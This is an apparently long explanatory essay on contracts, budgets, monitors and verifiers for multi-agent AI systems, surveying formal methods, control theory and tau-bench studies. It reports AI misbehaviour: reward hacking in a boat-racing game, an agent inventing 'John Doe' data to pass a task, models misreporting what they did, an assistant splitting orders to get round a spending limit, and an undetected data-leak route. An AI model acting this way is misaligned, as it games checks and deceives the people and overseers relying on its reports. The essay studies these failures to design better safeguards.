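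Rafael Dewes and Rayna Dimitrova developed quantitative contracts for such cases. They use a temporal logic in which a formula has a value between 0 and 1 instead of being true or false. The specification combines each agent's own task with a safety constraint they all share, such as "never two vans in the bay". The contracts describe how the agents coordinate to reach the best overall value that the outside world's behaviour allows. In the example, the seller could guarantee to wait whenever the carrier also needs the first hour.

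A verifier can then check each agent against its own contract without exploring every combination of the agents' states. Dewes and Dimitrova report that this makes verification more scalable and modular. The method needs a formal model of each agent, which is easier to provide for the seller's rule-based program than for the assistant.

### Budgets that agents pass on

Ye and Tan begin with a team of four research agents, two of which kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of 47,000 dollars. Their remedy for such cases is a conservation law. If agent j consumes cⱼ of a resource and the whole system has a budget B, then

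Σ cⱼ ≤ B

must hold for every resource. An agent that hires others can pass on only part of its own budget, so the limit also holds for agents hired further down the line.

Suppose the assistant has 500 euros and hires one agent to buy the plates and another to arrange delivery. It keeps 50 euros in reserve and assigns 400 to the plates and 50 to delivery. Each agent can stay within its own limit without knowing what the other spends. But the delivery agent can't accept an offer of 60 euros, even if the plates cost less than 400. Ye and Tan solve this by returning unused money to a shared pool. If the plates cost 380 euros, the pool grows to 70 and can cover the missing 10. But somebody then has to tell the delivery agent that the money is available.

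Money is easy to limit because the amount of a payment is known in advance. The number of tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes, is known only after a call. Ye and Tan tested their law on 50 research topics, with three agents sharing at most 100,000 tokens. They found no violation of the conservation law, although one agent used 56,000 tokens of its 40,000 before the monitor stopped it. Both can be true because the software enforced the law on the budgets it assigned, while the overrun was in what one agent consumed. If a call can use at most m tokens, a monitor can prevent overruns by allowing a call only when

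c + m ≤ b,

where c is the agent's consumption so far and b its budget. With a budget of 40,000 and calls of up to 8,000 tokens, no call could start after the agent had used 32,000.

In another experiment, Ye and Tan had pairs of agents write and review code for 70 programming problems. The contract limited each pair to 50,000 tokens and three rounds, while pairs without one had unlimited tokens and up to six rounds. Average use fell from 34,606 to 3,461 tokens with the contract. The share of solved problems also fell, from 60.0 to 52.9 per cent. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. Average use was so far below 50,000 tokens that the token limit can rarely have stopped a pair, so most of the saving probably came from the limit on rounds and from telling the agents about their budget. The agents all used Google's Gemini 2.5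 Flash models, so the experiments don't test budgets for agents built on different companies' models.

### Agents that comply only with some probability

A language model may follow a clause in one session and break it in an identical one, so Bhardwaj defines compliance in terms of probability and separates hard clauses, which allow no breach, from soft clauses, which allow one if the agent recovers in time. A hard clause might forbid leaking personal data, and a soft one might require a professional tone.

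Let H(t) and S(t) be the shares of hard and soft clauses that the agent meets at step t of a session with T steps. If the preconditions hold at the start, the agent satisfies the contract with parameters p, δ and k when

P(H(t) = 1 at every step) ≥ p

and

P(after every step t with S(t) < 1 − δ, S returns to at least 1 − δ by step min(t + k, T)) ≥ p.

With ten soft clauses, p = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and k = 3, the agent may break one soft clause at any time. If it breaks two at once, it has three steps to get back to keeping nine. It must recover in time in at least 95 per cent of sessions, and it must also keep every hard clause throughout at least 95 per cent of sessions.

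The definition doesn't limit how often an agent breaks soft clauses. With k = 3, an agent could repeatedly break them for three steps and recover for one, and it would still comply. Parties who object need an additional limit on the number of breaches.

Recovery can make a large difference over a long session. Suppose an agent complies at each step with probability q = 0.99 and recovers from a breach with probability r = 0.95. Over 100 steps, the probability that it never commits a breach is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Bhardwaj shows that the probability of recovering from every breach is at least

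1 − T(1 − q)(1 − r) = 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.95.

Bhardwaj describes this as turning exponential decay into linear decay, but the linear formula is only a lower bound. If steps are independent, the exact value is 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or about 0.951, and the decay is still exponential, though much slower. Recovery is also less useful for errors that are hard to undo, such as a payment to the wrong account, than for a rude reply.

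### The same contract on seven models

Bhardwaj tested the framework in 1,980 sessions with seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, xAI, Meta and Mistral. All seven took part in the main comparison of 420 sessions, and four of them in the other 1,560. Each model played a financial adviser under a contract with 12 clauses that could be checked at every turn. In half of the main sessions, the model had the rules in its prompt, a monitor checked its replies, and a soft breach led to a request for correction. In the other half, the model was given only the task.

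In the sessions with a contract, each model met on average between 88 and 100 per cent of the hard clauses. These averages are not the p in the definition, because a single hard breach in a session violates the hard guarantee. Mistral Large 3, the model with 88 per cent, averaged 4.23 hard breaches in six turns. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 1.93 with the contract and 2.07 without it.

The monitor found 5.2 to 6.8 soft breaches per session with a contract and at most 0.3 without one. Bhardwaj concludes that the contract revealed breaches that would otherwise have gone undetected. But the paper also reports running the same evaluator over the recorded sessions that had no contract, which should have revealed their soft breaches too. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* instead explains that the baseline was close to zero by construction, because nothing in those sessions could report a soft breach.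 Either way, the comparison doesn't show that the contract reduced soft breaches.

The differences in recovery matter most for a shared contract. Four models also had sessions of twelve turns:

| Model | Soft breaches per session | Successful recovery |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.7 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.6 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.8 | 50% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 19.3 | 17% |

GPT-5.2 always recovered, yet it averaged more than one soft breach per turn. Llama had the fewest breaches but recovered from only half of them. In a separate experiment with six-turn sessions, all four models had a 100 per cent recovery rate under the full contract, so recovery may depend on session length as well as on the model. A single k can therefore be easy to meet for one agent and too strict for another. Bhardwaj recommends adjusting the recovery method to each model.

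Independent replication would be valuable. Bhardwaj was the sole author, worked at the consultancy Accenture and had a patent pending, and the code was available only after legal clearance. GPT-4o-mini, one of the seven models, also judged the replies. The patent claim has since been withdrawn, and the August 2026 sequel has three authors and open-source code.

### Five agents in a row

Suppose five agents work in a chain, each complies with probability 0.95, and the result is good only if all five comply. If their failures are independent, the probability of a good result is

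0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774.

Bhardwaj also includes the four handoffs between the agents. If each succeeds with probability 0.98, the result falls to about 0.714.

Without independence, and leaving out the handoffs, the probability can be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.95. Imagine 100 runs in which each agent fails five times. If no two agents fail in the same run, 25 runs go wrong and 75 succeed. If all five agents fail in the same five runs, 95 succeed. The general bounds for m agents with probabilities p₁ to pₘ are

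max(0, Σpᵢ − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all comply) ≤ min pᵢ.

For four agents with a probability of 0.75 each, the lower bound is zero.

Bhardwaj's first paper warned that agents built on the same model could make the multiplied figure too optimistic for a chain. The sequel corrects this. Let c be the covariance of two agents' successes, which is positive if they tend to succeed and fail together. Then

P(both comply) = p₁p₂ + c

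P(both fail) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + c.

If c is positive, the chain is more reliable than multiplying the agents' individual reliabilities would suggest. But when one agent is supposed to catch the other's mistakes, a positive c is a problem because it makes the two more likely to fail together.

### How often different models fail together

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* tested dependence with two agents that worked one after the other on retail and financial tasks. Ordinary code, rather than a language model, scored their work. The first agent always used Mistral Small 24B, while the second agent's model varied. Each combination completed 6,000 tasks.

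| Second agent's model | Both failed | Expected if independent | Both failed, when at least one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 36.3% | 14.6% | 90.0% |
| Ministral 8B, also from Mistral | 38.2% | 19.9% | 73.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B, from Google | 33.1% | 14.0% | 79.4% |

When both agents used the same model, c was about 0.216. Both succeeded on 59.7 per cent of tasks, compared with the 38.1 per cent expected if their results were independent. They also failed together far more often than independence would predict, so a second copy of the model was a poor safeguard against the first one's mistakes.

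Using a different model reduced the dependence, but even with models from Mistral and Google, both agents failed together more than twice as often as they would have if their failures were independent. Some tasks may have been hard for every model.

Ministral failed on 50.8 per cent of tasks, often alone, which lowers its figure in the last column. That figure is therefore not good evidence that another model from the same vendor is a better choice than one from a different vendor. The log odds ratio, a measure of association that doesn't depend in this way on how often each agent fails, was 6.66 for identical models, 4.88 for the two Mistral models and 4.67 for Mistral and Google. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. The researchers disclose that they had registered a different main measure in advance and switched to the log odds ratio after seeing the data.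 Identical models also failed together more than different ones on the registered measure.

In a chain, the first agent's mistake can also cause the second one's. But identical models failed together more often even in two smaller experiments where the agents didn't see each other's work. It is less clear why changing the model helped, because the replacements differed in ability as well as training. The main experiment used only mid-sized models, so the numbers may not apply to the strongest current ones.

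If the parties can run the whole chain, they can count how often every agent complies. Otherwise, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* proposes measuring how often smaller groups of agents succeed together and calculating the lowest overall success rate consistent with those measurements. In a test with four agents and 717 tasks, all four succeeded 53.3 per cent of the time. Measurements of single agents and pairs gave a lower bound of 24.6 per cent, and adding groups of three raised it to 41.2 per cent, both with 95 per cent confidence.

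Fitting a standard statistical model of the dependence can give a higher figure but is riskier. In a simulation where the model was wrong in a way that data on pairs couldn't reveal, its supposed 95 per cent lower bound was correct in 36 per cent of trials with 250 tasks and 1 per cent with 2,000. More data made the estimate more precise but left it centred on the wrong value.

The guaranteed rate applies only to the kind of tasks, the model versions and the arrangement of agents that the parties measured. If the carrier updates its planner, the parties have to measure the rate again, even if the planner still meets its own contract.

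## Contracts that forbid too much or too little

The carrier, the seller and the assistant could all keep their contracts in every run, and the buyer could still lose money because the contracts permit the wrong things. Enforcement only holds agents to the permitted set. Let P be that set and Q the acceptable set, and read the backslash as "without". A contract has

- overconstraint if Q \ P is not empty, so it forbids some acceptable traces;
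- underconstraint if P \ Q is not empty, so it permits some unacceptable ones.

A contract is exact if P = Q. No trace is in both P \ Q and Q \ P, but both sets can contain traces, so one contract can forbid too much and too little. For example, if clause 1 counts payments without subtracting refunds, it forbids some purchases that the buyer would accept at their cost after refunds. The same clause permits the assistant to pay 500 euros for plates that another shop sells for 50.

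The faults also need different repairs. A new clause shrinks P, so it can remove unacceptable traces but can't restore acceptable ones. Restoring those takes an exception, which enlarges P. Parties who respond to every bad experience by adding a clause, and never add an exception, will end up with a contract that forbids too much.

### Two payments under five contracts

One can count the errors in a small example. The assistant makes exactly two payments, each of 100, 200, 300 or 400 euros, and the buyer accepts any pair that adds up to at most 500. There are 4 × 4 = 16 possible pairs when order counts. The buyer accepts 10 of them: four with a first payment of 100, three with 200, two with 300 and one with 400.

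| Contract | Permitted pairs | Acceptable pairs it forbids | Unacceptable pairs it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 100 per payment | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| At most 200 per payment | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| At most 300 per payment | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| At most 400 per payment | 16 | 0 | 6 |
| Running total of at most 500 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The cap of 300 forbids both too much and too little. It forbids 100 followed by 400 and 400 followed by 100, which the buyer would accept, but permits 300 followed by 300, which totals 600.

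If the language offers only caps, the parties have to trade one fault against the other, because raising a cap can only add permitted pairs. The best cap depends on how harmful each error is. If forbidding an acceptable pair does harm x, permitting an unacceptable one does harm y, and all 16 pairs are equally likely to come up, the total harm is 2x + y for the cap of 300, 6x for the cap of 200, and 6y for the cap of 400. The cap of 300 does the least harm of the three when y is between 0.4x and 4x.

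It is generous to assume that all pairs are equally likely, though. An assistant that tries to spend as much as it can will choose 300 and 300 every time, so allowing one unacceptable pair may do as much damage as allowing six.

A slightly richer language, in which a contract can set a different cap for each payment, does better. In that language, "at most 200, then at most 300" permits six pairs, all of them acceptable, whereas the uniform cap of 200 permits only four. A contract that limits the running total permits every acceptable pair and no unacceptable ones. The trade-off therefore arises from the particular language rather than from contracts in general.

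It also depends on the evidence available to the enforcer. An enforcer that can see only the current payment cannot apply a limit on the running total. Without a count of earlier payments, it can only apply the same cap to every payment. Wording and records therefore often need to be improved together.

### Laws that leave every agent a way to its goal

Research on robots produced an early theory of how strict such rules should be. Stanford planned to fill a building with a hundred or so mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) looked for rules, which they call social laws, that would keep such robots out of each other's way without a central controller or negotiation at every corner. A law that all robots keep to the right removes some of a programmer's options but lets the programmer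 rely on what the other robots will do.

Their test of a law starts from a set of focal states, the situations an agent may want to move between. A law is useful if, for any two focal states, the agent has a legal plan that takes it from one to the other whatever the other law-abiding agents do.

This catches a fault that a consistency check misses. Clause 2 forbids payment before delivery. Suppose the seller adds a clause, "no dispatch before payment". The contract is still consistent, because a trace in which nothing happens breaks neither clause. But the buyer can never get the goods and the seller can never get the money, so the contract isn't useful. A neutral party could solve the problem by taking the money before dispatch and passing it on after delivery, provided the seller's clause counts money held by the neutral party as payment and clause 2 doesn't.

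Shoham and Tennenholtz tried several laws on a square grid with n points along each side. Robots move one point at a time, and two robots collide when they are at the same point.

| Law | What a robot must be able to sense | Longest time for a trip of n steps |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows one fixed snaking route through all points | Nothing | About n² steps |
| Everyone goes round a loop but chooses its own path on one leg | Nothing | About 4n steps |
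| One-way streets with rules of priority at junctions | Robots at neighbouring points | About 3n steps |

On a grid with 1,000 points along each side, a robot following the snaking route can need almost a million steps to reach a neighboring point. Under the loop law, no trip takes more than about 4,000 steps. On the free leg, every robot takes some shortest path from near one corner to the opposite one. Any two robots start that leg at different times, so they are always at different distances from the far corner and can't meet. The loop law works with any number of robots below n, while the street law needs a grid that is large compared with the number of robots.

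The snaking route and the loop require the same senses, so the difference between a million steps and 4,000 comes from design alone. The parties face a real trade-off only after they have discarded contracts that others beat on both counts. Better evidence lets a robot under the street law take a fairly direct route to each goal, whereas a robot with several goals may have to go round the loop more than once.

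The general problem of finding a useful law is NP-complete, which means that a program can check a proposed law quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The problem is hard because banning one action can be what makes another work. In the proof, an agent has to get past a row of obstacles, and it has up to three ways to pass each one. Each way works only if the law bans a certain other action, which the agent may need at a later obstacle.

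The problem becomes tractable when agents are made of fairly independent components, such as a robot's position and its arm's position, and only a few laws affect each component. Designers also need to solve it only once, before the agents start, so a slow computation may be tolerable.

The theory assumes that everyone obeys. Shoham and Tennenholtz leave open what happens if some agents don't, and Tennenholtz (1998) points out that when each agent has a different designer, some laws might be irrational to follow. A contract for the sale has to be useful to all three parties and give each a reason to comply.

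### Removing bans that serve no purpose

A useful law may still forbid more than it needs to. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, call a useful law minimal if no law with only some of its bans is also useful.

Their example is a ring of stations on which several vehicles can move clockwise, move anticlockwise or stay put. A vehicle can see the two stations ahead of it and the two behind. If every vehicle must always move clockwise, there are no collisions and each one reaches every station, but the vehicles have no choice at all. A minimal law has just two rules:

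- A vehicle may not stay put if there is another vehicle at the station directly behind it.
- A vehicle may move anticlockwise only if the two stations behind it are free.

A vehicle must move forward when another is behind it, and otherwise it has some freedom. Relaxing either rule would make a collision possible unless the law also restricted forward movement.

There can be several minimal laws. If two different agents make the two payments in the earlier example, and neither can see what the other pays, the contract can only give each agent its own cap, and the caps must add up to at most 500. Caps of 100 and 400, 200 and 300, 300 and 200, or 400 and 100 are all minimal. The 200/300 splits permit six pairs of payments, and the 100/400 splits permit four. None is a looser version of another, so the parties have to choose on other grounds, such as which agent is more likely to need to make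 a large payment.

Lifting a ban for one agent can also harm another. If the carrier must deliver to the door, the buyer can get the parcel by waiting at home. If the contract is relaxed to allow delivery to a locker, waiting at home is no longer enough. The contract is still useful, because the buyer can be sure of getting the parcel by also arranging access to the locker, but that takes more work. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz therefore define a second kind of minimality that allows a relaxation only if every plan that worked before still works.

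Even deciding whether a useful law stays useful without one of its bans is NP-hard. If each of two agents only has to follow a known plan, a quick method can go through the plans step by step and ban only the actions that would push the other agent off its plan.

### The least restrictive supervisor

In some settings, there is one best answer to how much to forbid. Ramadge and Wonham (1989), in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, study a system that produces events and a supervisor that can block some of them. In a factory, for example, the supervisor might be able to prevent a machine from starting work but not from breaking down. Given a set of acceptable traces, they look for the largest subset to which the supervisor can confine the system.

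A set of traces is controllable if events the supervisor can't block never lead out of it. That is, if t is an unfinished trace in the set and such an event u can come next, then t followed by u is also in the set.

The union of two controllable sets is also controllable, because any unfinished trace in the union belongs to one of the two sets, and an unblockable event keeps it in that set. The union of all controllable subsets of the acceptable set is therefore controllable and contains every other such subset. It is the permitted set of the least restrictive supervisor, which rules out all unacceptable traces and as few acceptable ones as possible.

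Clause 2 is such a solution. Suppose the buyer doesn't mind paying early but never wants to pay for a parcel that gets lost. The trace "order, payment, delivery" is then acceptable. But the parcel may still get lost after "order, payment", and an enforcer that controls only the payments can't prevent that. It therefore has to rule out every trace that begins with "order, payment". This leaves only the traces in which payment comes after delivery or not at all.

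Clause 2 thus forbids some acceptable traces, and rewording it would not fix this as long as the enforcer can only block payments. The contract could permit early payment if a deposit holder had the power to refund the buyer whenever a parcel got lost, and the buyer found that acceptable.

Ramadge and Wonham illustrate the method with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms, where each one-way door is for one animal only. The supervisor can close every door except one. The animals must never be in the same room and must always be able to get back to where they started. In the least restrictive solution, if the cat leaves its room first, the supervisor shuts the mouse in and lets the cat roam the rest of the maze. If the mouse leaves first, the supervisor shuts the cat in and lets the mouse visit only rooms from which it can return.

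If finite automata describe the system and the acceptable traces, a program can compute the solution in time polynomial in their numbers of states. But the numbers of states multiply when several agents act in parallel. *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018) gives the example of ten machines with five states each, which together have about ten million states. The method also requires someone to specify the acceptable traces, and nobody has done this for clause 4.

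### Why there may be no single best contract

The argument for a largest solution holds only if the supervisor can observe every event. Suppose the seller's parcel-tracking program must never send out the buyer's address. The buyer's computer can block the program's access to the file with the address or to the internet. It monitors what the program sends but doesn't log which files the program reads.

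Two safe contracts are as permissive as they can be without becoming unsafe. One lets the program read the address but forbids it to send anything, and the other lets it send things but forbids it to read the address. If the buyer permits both actions at the start, the program can read the address undetected and then send it in a message that the computer has no grounds to block. No safe contract permits everything that these two permit, so there is no least restrictive safe contract. A log of file access would make one possible, because the computer could then allow messages only until the program first read the address.

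Bushkov, Yevtushenko and Villa (2009), in *Discussion on Supervisory Control by Solving Automata Equation*, give a counterexample with the same structure and only two events. In the general theory, the supervisor must treat two traces alike if they look the same to it. The union of sets of traces that each meet this condition may not meet it. Wonham and colleagues add that a designer would generally have no idea where to look among the possible solutions for one that can't be loosened further.

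A designer can recover a single best answer by accepting a stricter condition. Under one such condition, called normality, the supervisor blocks only events it can also see. Ramadge and Wonham apply it to two vehicles on a one-way track with four sections. The entrance to section 2 has a stoplight but no detector, so under normality the supervisor cannot use the light. Once the second vehicle has left the station, nothing can stop it before section 4, so it must wait in the station until the first vehicle reaches section 4. With a detector at section 2, a supervisor could let it leave earlier.

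*Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (2013) introduces a condition stricter than observability but less strict than normality. Merging contracts that meet this condition produces another that meets it, so a largest one exists. According to Wonham and colleagues, the condition also doesn't stop the supervisor from blocking events it can't see. The largest contract is the most permissive one that meets the condition, but a contract that doesn't meet it may be more permissive.

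### Tight for one agent and loose for another

The comparison of P and Q so far covers all traces, but each agent can produce only some of them. If Mᵢ is the set of traces that agent i can produce, the contract forbids too much for that agent when some trace in Mᵢ is in Q but not in P, and too little when some trace in Mᵢ is in P but not in Q. The same contract can therefore forbid too much for one agent and too little for another.

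A buyer might be willing to let an agent spend up to 150 euros a day without asking, but write this down as "no order above 100 euros without approval". A simple reordering program that places one order a day then can't buy a set of plates for 120 euros, although the buyer wouldn't mind. A more capable assistant splits its purchases into four orders of 90 euros and spends 360. Lowering the limit to 50 euros would block more of the simple program's orders, and the assistant could still spend 360 euros by placing eight orders of 45. A limit of 150 euros on each day's total would allow the plates and forbid the assistant from spending more than the buyer intended.

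A contract can become looser in this way without any change to its text. If the reordering program's maker replaces it with a language model that can split orders, Mᵢ grows and may include permitted traces that the buyer never considered.

Agents also differ in what they can perceive. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz describe a country road where drivers may overtake if nobody is coming the other way. At night, a driver with poor headlamps can't tell, and a ban on overtaking would be safer. The two researchers call a law simpler if it requires agents to distinguish fewer situations. Agents with weak sensors can follow a simple law, and it keeps working when a sensor fails. But it may stop agents that see well from doing harmless things.

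The parties can avoid choosing one level of strictness for every agent by making permission depend on evidence. For example, the contract could let an agent pay without confirmation if it has checked the carrier's digital signature, and require confirmation otherwise. The same rule applies to every agent, but one that can't check signatures has to ask for confirmation more often. The record must include the result of the check so that the other parties can tell whether the agent had permission.

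### Why contracts leave gaps

To economists, a complete contract specifies what happens for every action in every state of the world. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) reviews several decades of research that finds such contracts routinely impossible. It gives the example of a contract for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for 200 dollars, which looks complete. Taken literally, the contract obliges the seller to deliver even if a hurricane has destroyed the crop, and the buyer to pay even if the peas are rotten. Both parties would probably reject both results, so the contract forbids too much in the first case and too little in the second.

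The argument for incompleteness can be put in three steps:

1. For P to equal Q, the parties must foresee every circumstance that affects what they would accept, describe it in terms that a checker can apply, and give the checker a way to verify it, all at a cost that the sale justifies.
2. In almost any real dealing, at least one of these conditions fails.
3. Almost any real contract therefore forbids or permits something that it shouldn't.

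Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see the same problem in reward functions. They regard errors in these functions as routine and largely unavoidable, for much the same reasons that contracts have gaps. For example, OpenAI once trained a system to play a boat-racing game, using the game's points as the reward. The system learned to earn points by circling around the targets and never finished the race.

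The obvious objection is that if contracts have gaps because drafting is expensive, automation should close them. A language model can list thousands of things that might go wrong and draft a term for each in minutes, and programs can check the terms for contradictions.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's list of causes provides a way to test this, because drafting cost is only one of them.

| Why a contract leaves something out | Example from the sale | Does cheap detail help? |
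|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought of it | A strike closes the depot | Often |
| Writing the term costs too much | A rule for each kind of scratch | Yes |
| Proving a breach costs too much | A laboratory test for lead in a cheap plate | Only with reading and judging the evidence |
| No outsider can verify it | How gently the carrier handled the parcel | No |
| The parties will know more later | Postage in next year's orders | No |
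| One party gains by keeping quiet | The seller knows that a glaze cracks in dishwashers | Only if the buyer's assistant asks |

Another problem with the objection is that somebody has to know what the parties would accept. Twenty circumstances that may or may not occur can combine in 2²⁰ ways, or a little over a million. A model can write an answer for each combination, but the buyer can't read them all. Even if 99.9 per cent of the answers matched the parties' wishes, about a thousand would be wrong.

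The objection is strongest where only a few facts matter and all of them are on record. The rule for two payments is exact, and a contract about payments alone may be nearly exact. Being able to add detail easily should close many gaps in such contracts, but not gaps that depend on hidden facts or on what people have not yet decided they want.

More detail is not always better, either. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that rewarding measurable work may draw effort away from work that can't be measured. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving. Likewise, if the carrier pays a penalty for lateness but nobody can verify how it handles parcels, a higher penalty may lead to more broken plates. The buyer might do better with a smaller penalty, or none.

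### Ways to fill the gaps

One remedy is to leave a question open and renegotiate when the parties know more. Suppose the plates turn out to need special packaging, which costs the seller 15 euros and is worth 100 euros to the buyer. Any extra payment between those amounts leaves both better off. But if the buyer can no longer go elsewhere, the seller can hold out for 95. The original contract sets the starting point for this bargaining, so the parties can prepare for it even if they can't foresee the packaging. A clause that prices all extra work at cost plus 10 per cent would fix the payment at 16.50 euros.

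Agents can renegotiate within seconds, which makes this remedy easier for them than for people. The contract then has to specify which changes an agent may accept without asking its principal, because otherwise the agent could agree to remove every limit in it. An agent that benefits from the old terms may also withhold information that would lead the others to renegotiate.

A contract can also specify who decides in situations it doesn't cover. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield trace this idea to the economists Oliver Hart, John Moore and Sanford Grossman, who studied who should own an asset, such as a firm, when contracts about its use are incomplete. Joint profit is highest if the owner is the party whose decisions outside the contract affect that profit most. If a road is closed, the carrier's choice of route probably matters more than anything the buyer or the seller can do, so the contract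 could let the carrier decide.

Default terms apply wherever the parties have written nothing else. A checkable contract always has at least one, because its monitor must do something with an action that no clause mentions. If the monitor blocks such actions, gaps in the contract cause overconstraint, and if it allows them, gaps cause underconstraint. Referring them to a human avoids both problems but causes delay. The parties can set different defaults for different kinds of action. For example, they could block unknown kinds of payment, because payments are hard to reverse, and allow unknown kinds of message if they contain no personal data.

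Human contracts also rely on norms outside their text. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. One day there is a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because the reward doesn't account for vases. A human worker whose contract also left out vases would walk around it, knowing that courts, customers and colleagues would read a duty of care into the contract, and that breaking the vase could lead to a bill, a bad reputation or shame. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need AI systems that can consult such norms.

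They don't propose to build a fixed list of norms into the agent, because the right answer depends too much on the situation. If the boxes contain urgent medical equipment, the vase may not matter, unless it is sacred to the patients who need the equipment.

Agents of different kinds may disagree about what such norms require, just as they may disagree about "reasonable quality". The parties could name a common source, such as a trade association's published code of practice as it stood on the day they signed. The seller's maker could turn that code into rules, and every checker would use the same text. A code fixed on that date also has gaps, where the contract's own default applies.

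## What tests show about strict and loose contracts

Whether a contract's faults do any harm depends on what agents try to do, and finding that out takes tests. A test that can reveal both overconstraint and underconstraint needs three numbers:

- the share of unacceptable actions that the monitor blocks,
- the share of acceptable actions that it blocks as well, and
- the safe success rate, which is the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly and without a breach.

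For n tasks, let Rᵢ be 1 if task i ends correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let Vᵢ be 1 if the run contains a breach and 0 if it doesn't. The safe success rate is then

(1/n) Σ Rᵢ(1 − Vᵢ).

Suppose the assistant handles 100 sales and tries to pay once in each, 40 times before delivery and 60 times after. A monitor allows two of the early payments because of false scans and blocks three of the proper ones because their scans arrive late.

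| Monitor and assistant | Early payments blocked | Proper payments blocked | Sales completed properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 of 40 | 0 of 60 | 60 |
| Monitor blocks every payment | 40 of 40 | 60 of 60 | 0 |
| Monitor checks for a scan, assistant gives up when blocked | 38 of 40 | 3 of 60 | 57 |
| Same monitor, assistant tries again later | 38 of 40 | 3 of 60 | 98 |

The monitor that makes every sale impossible ranks best if monitors are judged only by how many early payments they block. The last two rows have the same blocking rate, 95 per cent, but one has 57 proper sales and the other has 98.

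Many runs can also be unsafe even when a monitor blocks a high proportion of unacceptable actions. If a monitor blocks each unacceptable action with probability 0.94 and its misses are independent, an agent that tries ten such actions in one run will get at least one through with probability 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46 per cent.

The testers also need a standard of acceptable behaviour that doesn't come from the monitor's rules. The count of SOTERIA's breaches had no such standard.

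### The verifier tax

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured blocking and safe success on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The agent talks to a customer played by another language model and changes records in a database. The task counts as a success if the final database matches a reference version.

The tests covered 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks, using two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three set-ups. In the first, the model called its tools directly. In the second, the same model also acted as a planner and as a verifier that judged each action by general criteria. The third and strictest set-up added safety rules to the verifier's prompt, such as confirming the customer's identity before changing a booking. The verifier returned each rejected action to the agent with an objection, but after three rejections in one turn,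 the last proposal went through anyway. Each model attempted every task three times in each set-up, for a total of 2,970 runs.

An auditing program then searched the runs for three kinds of violation: changing records before an identity check, making an irreversible transaction without the customer's consent, and using invented data.

In retail, the verifier stopped 94.1 per cent of GPT-OSS-20B's non-compliant proposals. The table compares direct tool use with the strictest set-up.

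| Model and tasks | Correct, no verifier | Correct, verifier with rules | Correct and safe, no verifier | Correct and safe, verifier with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The highest safe success rate in the study was 5.3 per cent, for GLM-4-9B on airline tasks with the verifier that had no rules.

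Sah and colleagues attribute the low rates to agents inventing data and failing to find a permitted alternative after a block. In one retail task, the customer was reluctant to share personal details. GPT-OSS-20B, working without a verifier, looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The test software accepted this and opened an account, and the run counted as a success. Such inventions account for over 93 per cent of the model's violations in retail.

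The paper's figures suggest that the verifier's rejections did little to lower the success rate. Among runs with a verifier, 18.7 per cent of those with a rejection but no tool error succeeded, compared with 21.3 per cent of those with neither. The two models failed most tasks in both groups.

In the original "verifier tax" results, safe success was at least as high with the rule-based verifier in all four rows, though the agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. These results don't support the claim that enforcement lowers safe success, which is what the term "verifier tax" suggests and how Dantas and colleagues summarise the claim in their rating of the evidence.

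The verifier stopped 94 per cent of bad proposals but left almost no safe successes. One likely reason is that its prompt told it to approve every search for a customer's identity. A search for an invented name would pass, although the auditing program counts it as a violation. Most violations occurred in these searches, where the verifier's rules were too loose by the auditing program's standard. Sah and colleagues propose a programmed check that rejects any identifier that hasn't already appeared in the session.

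Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest certainty rating because it comes from one study in a narrow simulated setting and nobody has replicated its figures. They mention two other benchmarks with a similar pattern. On one, the best agent completed fewer than 40 per cent of tasks while respecting every safety constraint, but no monitor blocked its actions. On the other, an agent designed for safety did much better than the ordinary ones.

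### Improper successes by larger models

Larger models complete far more tasks, but they often do so improperly. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran three of them on τ-bench without a monitor. They then disqualified every success in which the agent broke or misstated a rule, misreported data, claimed to have done something it hadn't, or disregarded the customer's wishes or questions.

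| Model | Retail, all successes | Retail, proper successes | Airline, all successes | Airline, proper successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Mistral-Large-3 scores higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking in retail when only the result counts, but lower when conduct counts too. GPT-5 judged all the runs, including its own. People who reviewed samples of its findings agreed with about nine in ten, but this kind of review is better at finding false alarms than violations that GPT-5 missed.

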